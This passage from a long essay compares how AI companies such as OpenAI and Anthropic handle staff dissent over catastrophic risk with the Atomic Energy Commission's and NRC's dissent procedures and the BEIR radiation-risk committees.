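Regulators could compare a radiation dose limit with natural background radiation, which no company controlled. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the risk from competitors' models, which OpenAI considers when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. But developers create that risk themselves, so each release can raise the level of risk against which the next one looks acceptable.

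AI risk also has no agreed unit like the rem, which lets regulators add up radiation doses from different sources. There is no way to add a model's skill at hacking to its knowledge of viruses. The companies do not share a definition of catastrophe either. OpenAI defines severe harm as starting at thousands of casualties, while California's AI safety law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, without a number. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with legal requirements, acknowledges that the company's two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

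Radiation experts learned from decades of studying bomb survivors that some early assumptions were wrong. If the worst fears about AI are correct, no one will survive to do a comparable study. Smaller accidents like the one at Hugging Face provide some evidence, but it is hard to know what they imply about a much more capable system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to document safety before continuing any major training run. It also acknowledges that this documentation is hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complications.

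Finally, AI researchers can leave more easily than Tamplin, who had few places to do the same work without the Commission's money. An unhappy researcher at OpenAI can move to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or start a company. In Hirschman's terms, easy exit should make voice more effective. But if the researcher objects to the race between companies, joining a competitor does nothing to stop it and may speed it up.

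### The group that founded Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with several colleagues to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked him and said he looked forward to working together in the future.

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said that he cared about how a company commercialized its technology, and that he thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision when he could pursue his own. Many people had inferred that the group left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because OpenAI had begun to sell its technology. Amodei rejected both explanations, and had himself helped commercialize GPT-3, an early language model.

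By that account, the founders did not leave over a single decision or risk estimate. Their departure had larger consequences than any from the Commission, because Gofman could campaign against the agency but could not start a rival to it. Anthropic gave people worried about safety another place to work and became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

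Leike explained his departure on the social network X, writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, made no such complaint. He said he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally, which turned out to be a new company called Safe Superintelligence. Many observers connected his departure with the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported and then publicly regretted. The connection is plausible, but Sutskever did not give the episode as his reason for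 leaving.

Two departures in April 2024 had attracted less attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless safety document with outside researchers, and that he had earlier annoyed executives by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him over his security concerns. As in Tamplin's case, an independent inquiry might have helped, but none seems to have taken place.

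Kokotajlo told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left. He described people individually giving up, not an organized protest. The count was his own, and some of those who left probably had other reasons. Losing that share of a specialized group could still easily weaken the arguments for caution inside the company, the effect Hirschman feared.

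### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but they made his explanation harder to believe. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and dropped the terms from its exit papers.

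Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a second dispute that July, when insiders said OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to stop staff from raising such concerns, and it published its internal reporting policy a few months later.

Because of these terms, if someone left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing critical, that is only weak evidence that they had no criticisms.

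On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The thirteen asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

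The last request was the most contentious, because a company has legitimate secrets and an employee may be wrong about what counts as a risk. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 one of its cofounders acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In its scaling policy, the company now promises that no such clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

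### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only AI, and that he had seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. He planned to study poetry. He did not describe any specific misconduct, though some readers took the letter as an accusation against Anthropic. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been in charge of safety for the whole company.

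In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, wrote in the *New York Times* that she had resigned over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared the company would be tempted to exploit what people had told the chatbot in confidence. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. This was a serious disagreement about ethics, but it had little to do with the thresholds in safety frameworks.

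Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 over concerns about catastrophic risk. Coxon, who was 27, was not on the safety staff. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had received.

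Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Amodei then wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and published a plan that involved continuing to build AI.

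The blogger paddo's conclusion that the disagreement "was never about the facts" is mostly right about the size of the danger. But Coxon and Amodei still seem to disagree about whether Anthropic's participation makes a catastrophe less likely, a factual question that nobody can test in advance. Critics could also point to a broken promise. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), a report on Coxon, noted that Anthropic had removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

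### How far this is already a fracture

Some former employees now put pressure on the companies from outside. Kokotajlo runs a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI and warns about them. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and OpenAI said it fully supported his decision. He later started an institute that promotes outside audits of AI developers. Politicians have also taken up the insiders' warnings. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

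But other former employees do work that depends on the companies' cooperation. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, went on to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of its British counterpart. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR, which tests what AI models can do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR as one of four groups that the company would let examine its models and safeguards on its premises, whereas the Commission never invited Tamplin back to inspect its work.

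Many departures had nothing to do with risk, so counting every exit from an AI company as a protest would greatly overestimate the size of the split. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, but said that a lack of support for that research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Six months later he left Anthropic for a startup. In 2025 Meta used enormous pay packages to hire researchers away from several rivals.

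People who stayed at AI developers publicly agree with people who left, which is the strongest evidence against a split into two settled camps. Gofman's two evening visitors would support him only in private, but Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon under their own names within a day. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives also called for a slowdown.

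OpenAI split internally in 2024, when it lost the leaders of a safety team, dissolved the team and had to disown its exit agreements. The industry as a whole is still only partly divided. People on both sides often accept similar estimates of the danger and can move between employers. They disagree more about whether a company that calls its own product a threat to humanity can be trusted to stop, and Anthropic made that harder to believe when it withdrew its promise to pause. Money may also deepen the split. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, which would give its staff a large financial interest in the company's continued growth.

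## Dissent procedures inside an institution

When the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff lost the argument for numerical limits in February 1970, their objections stayed in the agency's files. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited that staff, now gives employees two formal ways to object. They can refuse to approve a draft (non-concurrence), or they can challenge a position the agency has already adopted by filing a differing professional opinion, which the agency must review and answer. The NRC has used both for about twenty years or more, long enough for their weaknesses to show. OpenAI also has a procedure for staff with safety concerns, but guarantees them much less.

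### Objecting to a draft

Before an NRC manager signs a document, it circulates among the staff involved, who record their agreement. The NRC (2020) lets employees non-concur if they wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document, or if they are on the list of people who have to agree. Other employees need a manager's permission, and contractors cannot use the procedure. The NRC normally expects employees to try an informal discussion first.

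An employee who still objects explains why on a form and proposes alternatives. The employee and a coordinator agree on a summary of the issues, and the coordinator consults the other people involved. If the employee wants a written answer, the coordinator drafts one detailed enough for an outsider to follow. The completed form goes to everyone on the list, and people who had already agreed to the document may change their minds.

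The senior executive one level above the document's signer makes the final decision on the objection, and no independent panel reviews it. However, the signer normally has to wait until the evaluation is complete before signing, and must consult the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs both procedures, before making an exception. One employee can therefore delay a document, but only until the agency answers the objection. Managers may not hold the employee responsible for the delay.

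If the document goes to the commissioners, the form goes with it. This would help staff whose managers had kept an objection from reaching the commissioners. It would have done little for the staff of 1970, who had persuaded most of the commissioners but lost because of Holifield's threat.

### Contesting an established position

More people can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC (2023) accepts them from contractors and employees, except the commissioners and some confidential or policy-making appointees. It does not accept anonymous opinions, but a manager can submit one for someone who wants to stay unnamed. It also turns away objections it has already considered unless there is significant new information.

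The filer describes the agency's position, the objection to it, and what could happen if the agency does not change course. The filer can also nominate people for the review panel, which normally has three members, including one of those nominees. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and cannot be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The agency excludes, as far as possible, anyone who helped form the disputed position.

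The panel and the filer agree on a summary of the issues. The panel then reads records, interviews people and, if necessary, consults outside experts. It is supposed to disregard the filer's qualifications and motives, so Totter's complaint that Gofman and Tamplin had done no experiments of their own would have been irrelevant. Filers are also asked to avoid derogatory or unprofessional statements, a rule Gofman would have had trouble following.

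The panel only gives advice. The head of the office that issued the disputed position normally makes the decision and has to explain it in writing. This is the weakest part of the procedure, because the person deciding whether the office made a mistake is often responsible for its work. An employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Contractors cannot appeal. An appeal does not require a new panel, and the decision on appeal is final.

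In 2023 the agency aimed to screen an opinion within 10 business days, attempt an informal settlement in another 10, form a panel in 10, receive the panel's report in 75 and issue a decision in 30. The total was 135 business days, or 27 weeks. An employee then had 15 business days to appeal, and the agency aimed to decide the appeal within 77. An employee who appealed on the last day could wait more than ten months for a final answer, even if the agency met every goal.

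The disputed position usually stays in force during the review, and the filer still has to carry out work based on it. The agency can act sooner if there is an immediate danger. When the case closes, the filer can ask the agency to publish the file, but managers decide whether to publish it and what to redact.

If the agency publishes the file and later seeks public comment on the disputed document, it must mention the differing opinion in its notice. In 1970 the Commission received eighty comments on its "as low as practicable" rule from people who could not have known that its staff had drafted numbers for the rule.

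### What happened to people who objected

The most detailed evidence on how the NRC treats dissenters is a study by its Office of Enforcement. The agency released the study, with parts blacked out, in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), after a request from David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Lochbaum (2018) points out in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that the study's author had managed both procedures for many years, so the criticism came from someone who knew them well.

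The study drew on a series of staff surveys. In 1994, 25 percent of respondents thought the climate for filing a differing opinion was favorable, and 40 percent thought it was not. Some believed that filing one was "suicidal to your career". In later surveys, staff were more positive about speaking up in general.

| Statement | Share agreeing in an earlier survey | Share agreeing in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
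| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| Staff can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

The first two figures had not changed significantly since 2009. According to Lochbaum, nearly 80 percent of staff typically answered these surveys, so the results do not reflect only a few unhappy people.

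Staff were less confident about the formal procedures. In 2015 about 62 percent said they would be willing to use one, and about 15 percent said they would not. Of those unwilling, 82 percent cited fear of negative consequences, which is about 12 percent of everyone who answered. About a third thought that using the procedures damages a career, and about half did not know. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) listed the procedures among the three areas where the agency could improve most.

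The NRC also judges whether workers at nuclear plants feel free to raise concerns. When 20 percent or more fear retaliation, the NRC has usually considered that plant managers may need to act. By the study's estimate, about 20 percent of the NRC's own staff believed speaking up could lead to reprisal.

It is harder to tell how often reprisal happened. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower performance ratings right after filing a non-concurrence, but could not show that the filing was the reason. Ratings go up and down anyway, so a comparison with similar colleagues who had not objected would have been more informative. The study found what appeared to be five reports of reprisal in three years. Reprisal may have been rare, or people may have been afraid to report it, and the agency kept no central record that could help settle which. Among employees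 who left between January 2014 and March 2017 and answered an exit survey, 7 percent named fear of reprisal as a factor.

The Office of Enforcement also surveyed people who had used the procedures, and many believed they had suffered for it. The agency blacked out the figures, saying that so few people had answered that readers might identify them. Lochbaum obtained the missing page about differing professional opinions from confidential sources. He inferred from the percentages that nine people had answered the survey in 2013. In 2016 every result was 0 or 100 percent, and everyone who answered reported a negative consequence, but he conceded that only one person might have answered.

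Lochbaum thought the study as a whole made it "crystal clear" that the NRC had a chilled work environment. He was right by the agency's definition, which requires only that the perception of reprisal extend beyond an isolated case. But that definition is so broad that most large employers would probably meet it. The evidence better supports the NRC study's narrower conclusion that reprisal might not be widespread, but the belief in it may have kept people quiet.

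The study suggested a general policy against reprisal for raising safety concerns, because the existing rules covered only people who used particular procedures. Some members of the study's advisory group thought this was unnecessary. By July 2023 the agency had adopted a policy for handling such complaints.

### Whether the objections changed anything

In 2018 the NRC also reviewed how well the procedures worked. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns from sources including managers, people who had filed objections, power companies and the Union of Concerned Scientists. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay. The agency had not recorded the data needed to confirm or refute the others, such as those about the reviewers' independence or the quality of their work.

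NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration were no better at measuring the results of their dissent procedures, which they evaluated only by surveying staff. A survey of attitudes cannot show whether NASA's process, often cited as a lesson of the Columbia shuttle accident, has improved any decisions.

A panel of NRC employees can find against the NRC. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two cases in which this happened. In one, the panel upheld a complaint that the agency had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia Generating Station. In the other, inspectors had cited the Cooper plant in Nebraska for five violations in 2017, and the panel agreed with an NRC employee who argued that the violations were unjustified. So dissenters at a safety regulator do not always want more caution, and a fair procedure will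 sometimes lead to less. However, a critic of the agency chose these two cases, and they cannot show how often a panel sides with the dissenter.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI published its internal reporting policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy*, on January 12, 2026. It covers employees, interns, contractors and others who work for the company. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of a safety policy, from "AI Safety Concerns", which include dangerous behavior by a model and inadequate safeguards.

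OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and products. Staff who are uncomfortable with that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team at any time. Since April 2024, they have also been able to report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the same team manages.

Compliance then consults people who know the subject to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, "based on sufficient information". If so, it can conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision in the proper hands. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations about dangerous models, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that the process is not a formal investigation.

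The company promises more to people who report misconduct than to those who raise safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, and normally provides an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it does not promise an independent panel, written reasons, a deadline or an appeal. Compliance is supposed to help ensure "timely consideration" and to communicate the outcome as far as appropriate. An anonymous reporter will at least learn that the review has ended.

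The Atomic Energy Commission could easily have passed this test. In October 1969 its five commissioners were the right people to decide on radiation limits, and they had heard both sides before they rejected the deep cuts. A reviewer who asked only whether the right people had decided on sufficient information could have closed the case without considering whether power plants could reasonably release less. An NRC panel would have had to consider the argument itself.

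OpenAI has a reasonable motive for the design, because safety decisions often depend on technical context that a compliance officer lacks, and a company cannot open an investigation every time two researchers disagree. OpenAI tells staff in the policy that if a decision was well intentioned, well reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". But a review that mainly checks how the company made a decision will do little for a researcher who thinks the decision itself was wrong.

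An intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, so reporting one leads to an investigation. The policy also lists noncompliance with the company's Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, so an unintentional violation may get only the weaker review. Someone who believes that OpenAI followed the framework but that the framework's threshold is too high also has to rely on the weaker review.

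In some ways OpenAI's procedure offers employees more than the NRC's. OpenAI accepts anonymous concerns at every stage, including before anyone has drafted a decision. A concern can also reach a committee of the board, whereas most appeals at the NRC end with the agency's top staff official. But Compliance decides whether to send a concern to the committee, and the employee has no right to require it.

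OpenAI bans retaliation, including cutting someone's responsibilities or a pattern of deliberately isolating them, so in principle the ban would cover what happened to Tamplin. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and Livermore's managers said that some of Tamplin's staff had to move because their work no longer deserved support. At OpenAI, the company's own investigators would normally decide which description was true, though staff may also report to outside authorities without telling the company.

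Confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. An OpenAI researcher therefore has no equivalent of the NRC employee's right to ask for the file to be published.

### How the procedures compare

Anthropic set out a narrower channel in the October 2024 version of its scaling policy. Staff could anonymously report possible violations of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised to investigate these reports, protect the staff who made them from retaliation, and provide a way to send complaints about the officer to members of the board. This is a sensible way to catch violations, but it did not give a formal hearing to staff who thought Anthropic was following the policy but that the policy was too weak.

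| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion | OpenAI safety concern | Anthropic scaling policy, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it | The executive above the document's signer | A panel, normally of three; an office head decides | Compliance team, with company experts | Responsible Scaling Officer, or board members if the report is about the officer |
| Written answer | On request | Yes | Not promised | Not promised |
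| Appeal | None, but the employee can later file a differing opinion | Yes, for employees | Not promised | Not promised |
| Publication | If management agrees | If management agrees | Not promised | Not promised |
| Protection | Ban on reprisal | Ban on reprisal; a manager can file for an unnamed employee | Ban on retaliation; anonymous reports | Promise of protection from retaliation; anonymous reports |
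| Power to delay a decision | Normally, until the agency has evaluated the objection | None | None | None |

The companies protect people who report a violation better than people who disagree with a policy. Yet most of those who left the nuclear program or an AI developer over risk were not accusing anyone of breaking a rule. Gofman and Tamplin, for example, agreed that nuclear plants were operating within the dose limit but thought the limit was wrong.

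### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its safety staff had found. This is good evidence that those staff had influence, and it supports the company's claim that ordinary working channels can deal with safety concerns.

This case is much weaker evidence about dissent, because the safety staff were doing their assigned job and the company acted on what they found. Nobody is known to have used the Raising Concerns Policy or to have overruled a reluctant executive. The original Astra release would have been a harder test. OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards were good enough, so an employee who disagreed would have been contesting the company's official judgment.

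### Delay

The most common complaint about the NRC's procedures is that they take too long. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News (*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026) that the agency had been "pretty slow" to resolve objections and that many of them had little to do with safety. Congress had already told the NRC to keep the effect of a dissent on the agency's schedule in proportion to the safety issue. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) also asked for quicker answers and for ways to settle disputes without sending them up the hierarchy.

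In March 2026 the agency cut its target for reviewing a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Non-concurrences, which had been taking 59 business days, are now supposed to take 11 to 15. Reviewers will work on an objection full-time instead of fitting it around their other duties, which could save a lot of time without making the review worse. The agency finished two trial non-concurrences in an average of 7.5 business days.

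Those trials are weak evidence of how the process would handle harder cases. A panel used to have 75 business days just to write its report, and now the whole process is supposed to take about four weeks at most, less than a third of that time. If a dispute depends on a new calculation or contested evidence, even four weeks may be only long enough to repeat what the agency already believes.

The agency also uses a new screening tool to rank objections by their importance for safety, and it will spend more on those that rank higher. This makes sense when both sides agree about what is at stake, but they often disagree about the size of the risk. Whoever ranks the objection then has to judge part of the dispute before the review begins. In 1969 the Commission's staff would surely have given Gofman and Tamplin's objection a low rank, because they expected nuclear plants to cause less than one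 cancer a year.

Delay is a more serious problem for an AI developer. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a critical cyber risk, while the NRC's old target for handling a differing opinion was 27 weeks. A procedure that slow would often end after the company had replaced the model. The new target for non-concurrence, two to three weeks, would have fit within the 27 days before Astra's release.

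The total delay would also be modest if AI staff objected as rarely as the NRC's do. Each year the NRC makes thousands of decisions, and its staff use the two procedures about ten times or fewer. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) covered about 2,802 employees, so ten uses a year is roughly one for every 280. The rate might be higher at a company where many researchers think the product could cause a catastrophe.

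### Misuse

An employee could use a formal objection to stall a project, pursue a grudge or reopen an argument already lost. The NRC guards against this by excluding personnel disputes and repeated objections, and by limiting non-concurrence mostly to people who worked on the document. The Federal Aviation Administration is stricter, allowing non-concurrence only with its management directives, and only over serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process.

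The NRC managers whom Harrison interviewed opposed stricter rules for accepting objections. They preferred to accept cases and spend less effort on the minor ones. The agency gets ten or fewer cases a year, so it has more reason to worry about people who stay silent than about people who object too much. A strict rule also gives managers an easy way to reject an objection without answering it.

The ban on reprisal could also be abused, if a poor performer files an objection to avoid discipline. The NRC therefore allows supervisors to continue unrelated personnel actions against someone who has filed. That is fair to managers, but it leaves the filer with the familiar difficulty of proving that an action was in fact related to the objection.

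### Dissent that changes nothing

A procedure can also make an institution look open while its decisions stay the same. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a review of dissent channels at six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that many employees considered the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation. Harrison reported that people interviewed at the NRC widely agreed the agency would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing.

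In a 2026 paper, NRC staff proposed changes to reactor inspections, including the test for whether an inspector's finding counts as more than minor. The paper records that somebody had filed a non-concurrence about that test and that the staff considered it. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) shows that the commissioners approved the changes, including the new test, on March 25. They may have had good reasons. But an outside reader would need the written evaluation to tell whether the objection was weighed and rejected or simply ignored, because a sentence saying that the staff "considered an alternative view" is consistent with either.

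A written answer is valuable because it commits the institution to reasons that the dissenter can challenge on appeal and that later evidence can prove wrong. If the Commission had answered its regulatory staff in writing in 1969 and published the exchange, critics would have known that some officials agreed with them, and the commissioners would have had to defend their reasons as well as their good intentions.

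Publication may also lead staff to trust the procedure more. The Food and Drug Administration got better survey results after it made differing opinions much more visible, and Harrison recommended that the NRC be more open about how its cases end. An AI developer would have to remove trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, as the NRC removes sensitive information about nuclear plants, but it could still show other staff the objection and its reasons for rejecting it.

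## Expert panels, outside review and published disagreement

An institution that reviews its own staff's objections is judging its own decisions. The government asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises federal agencies, to review Gofman and Tamplin's claims. Every member of the committee that examined them, BEIR I, accepted the substance of its report. A later committee, BEIR III, divided so sharply that the academy withdrew one version of its report and published the next with two dissents included.

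### What BEIR I was asked

The National Research Council's *Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1972) reproduces the academy's contract, which required it to work "independently and not as an agent of the Government". The committee had to review the science, recommend a basis for judging low doses, make whatever risk estimates it thought appropriate, and explain what they meant. Its task did not include setting a limit, and it declined to propose one.

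Its conclusion that the 170-millirem guide was unnecessarily high therefore depended more on what the country needed than on biology. According to the National Academies Press' *Summary and Recommendations*, the committee expected that for decades all man-made sources except medicine would give the average American no more than a few millirem a year. It also called medical exposures unnecessarily high wherever doctors could reduce them without losing any benefit. But it warned against spending large sums to remove small risks when the money could do more good elsewhere.

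Both sides could find support in the committee's findings. The Commission's defenders could point out that the committee had rejected Gofman and Tamplin's risk per rad and expected very little exposure from nuclear power. Gofman and Tamplin could cite its central estimate of about 6,000 cancer deaths a year at the permitted average, or 2 percent of all cancer deaths. The committee also said, as the two men had since 1969, that nobody could assume cancer was a smaller danger than the inherited mutations that had prompted the guide.

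Calabrese treats the outcome as a victory for them, though he thinks it was a mistake. He says BEIR I recommended the linear model in 1972, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted it for radiation and then extended it to chemicals that cause cancer. The Institute of Medicine instead says the report extrapolated in a straight line without dealing with the shape of the dose-response curve. The committee had kept the straight line on pragmatic grounds without settling the question, which caused trouble for its successor.

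The committee's membership gave Gofman and Tamplin some reason to complain. Victor Bond, who had mocked their "fictitious dose", sat on both the main committee and its cancer subcommittee. In the report, the National Research Council thanks outsiders who met with the subcommittees, including Lauriston Taylor, Lester Rogers of the Commission's regulatory staff, Lederberg and Alice Stewart, but does not list Gofman or Tamplin. The committee did consider their argument, since an appendix analyzed published viewpoints, but Bond, one of their sharpest critics, helped to judge it, and they apparently did not get to answer questions. The committee called the existing guide unnecessarily high, so it was hardly doing the Commission's bidding, but on the risk per rad, a fairer panel would have included somebody from Gofman and Tamplin's side or left Bond out.

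The agencies that published the report added a notice that publication meant neither approval nor rejection. They did not have to respond to the report, but they did use it. William Mills, an EPA official, told the *Baltimore Sun* that his agency had "made great use" of BEIR I in setting standards for nuclear power plants (Knudson, 1980).

### How BEIR III came apart

In 1976 the EPA asked the academy to update the 1972 report. The new committee had 22 members. Its first chairman left in July 1977 to run the National Cancer Institute. His successor was Edward Radford, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh who had served on BEIR I.

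In a dissent printed in the National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), Radford writes that the cancer subcommittee voted in October 1977 to use the linear model for every cancer except leukemia. The academy's staff wanted the report finished in 1978, and Radford thought BEIR I had covered the basic issues thoroughly, so he did not use meetings to debate whether the model was right. The subcommittee met for the last time in December 1978. Skipping the debate was a poor way to save time, because the members spent more than a year on estimates that depended on its outcome.

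Radford presented the report at a crowded press conference on May 2, 1979, soon after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Harald Rossi, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, then presented a minority report with a much lower estimate and said that other members were coming to agree with him. Radford took the microphone and challenged him to a debate.

Philip Handler, the academy's president, was listening at the back of the auditorium. He told Knudson he was "aghast", because the two men had had two years to argue it out in committee. He stopped distributing the report. Handler also said the minority view was by then really the majority view, "if you count noses". If he was right, the version released in May no longer represented the committee, and he had a good reason to withdraw it.

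Handler appointed seven members to rewrite the cancer estimates and deliberately left out Radford and Rossi. Albert Hilberg, who had been the academy's staff scientist for the committee, said the group was stuck between the linear and quadratic models until Jacob Fabrikant asked whether there was a middle ground. They settled on the linear-quadratic model.

The academy sent the final report to the EPA in July 1980. Most members preferred the compromise, and the report also gave estimates from the other two models. Radford and Rossi each refused to endorse it. Their dissents, 28 and 6 pages long, appeared without review or editing. Radford complained that his subcommittee had never met to approve the new text. The academy had asked for comments by mail, and few members had replied.

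### The case for each curve

Radford and Rossi drew opposite conclusions from the same data on atomic bomb survivors. Specialists at the time believed the Hiroshima bomb had exposed people to many neutrons and the Nagasaki bomb to hardly any. Rossi plotted cancer deaths against dose and found no excess at Nagasaki below about 300 rads, measured in the open air. At Hiroshima, the excess appeared at much lower doses. He inferred that neutrons had caused most of Hiroshima's extra cancers and that gamma rays did very little harm at low doses. A curve that rose with the square of the dose fitted the Nagasaki deaths best.

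Rossi and a colleague, Albrecht Kellerer, also had a theory that a lasting injury to a cell forms when two smaller injuries combine. The chance of getting both smaller injuries rises with the square of the dose if separate particles or rays cause them, and in direct proportion to the dose if a single track causes both. The theory therefore predicts a mixture of the two patterns, and the dose at which they contribute equally depends on how close together the smaller injuries must be to combine. Radford cited calculations that put this dose for gamma rays anywhere from about 30 rads to about 400. At 400, the theory itself would predict a nearly straight line at the doses in dispute. Rossi did not claim that the theory could settle the shape of the curve for human cancer, and relied on it mainly to argue that neutrons are especially harmful at low doses.

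Radford thought Rossi relied too heavily on the Nagasaki deaths. Only 684 adults in the study there had received more than 200 rads, and one low reading in that range did much to flatten the line. Death certificates also missed many cancers, and autopsies showed that they were wrong about lung cancer in more than half of cases. The diagnosed cancers in Nagasaki's registry fitted a straight line, as Rossi conceded, though he trusted the registry less. Radford added that most of about 50 studies of other groups, such as patients and miners, found similar risks per rad. This is a reasonable argument for a common risk at fairly high doses, but a weaker one at 10 rads, where few of the studies had useful data.

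Radford accepted a curve for leukemia because many leukemias involve a chromosome rearrangement that requires two breaks. He wrote that "the leukemia tail is still wagging the radiogenic cancer dog," objecting to the rewriting group's use of the leukemia data to shape its curve for all the other cancers.

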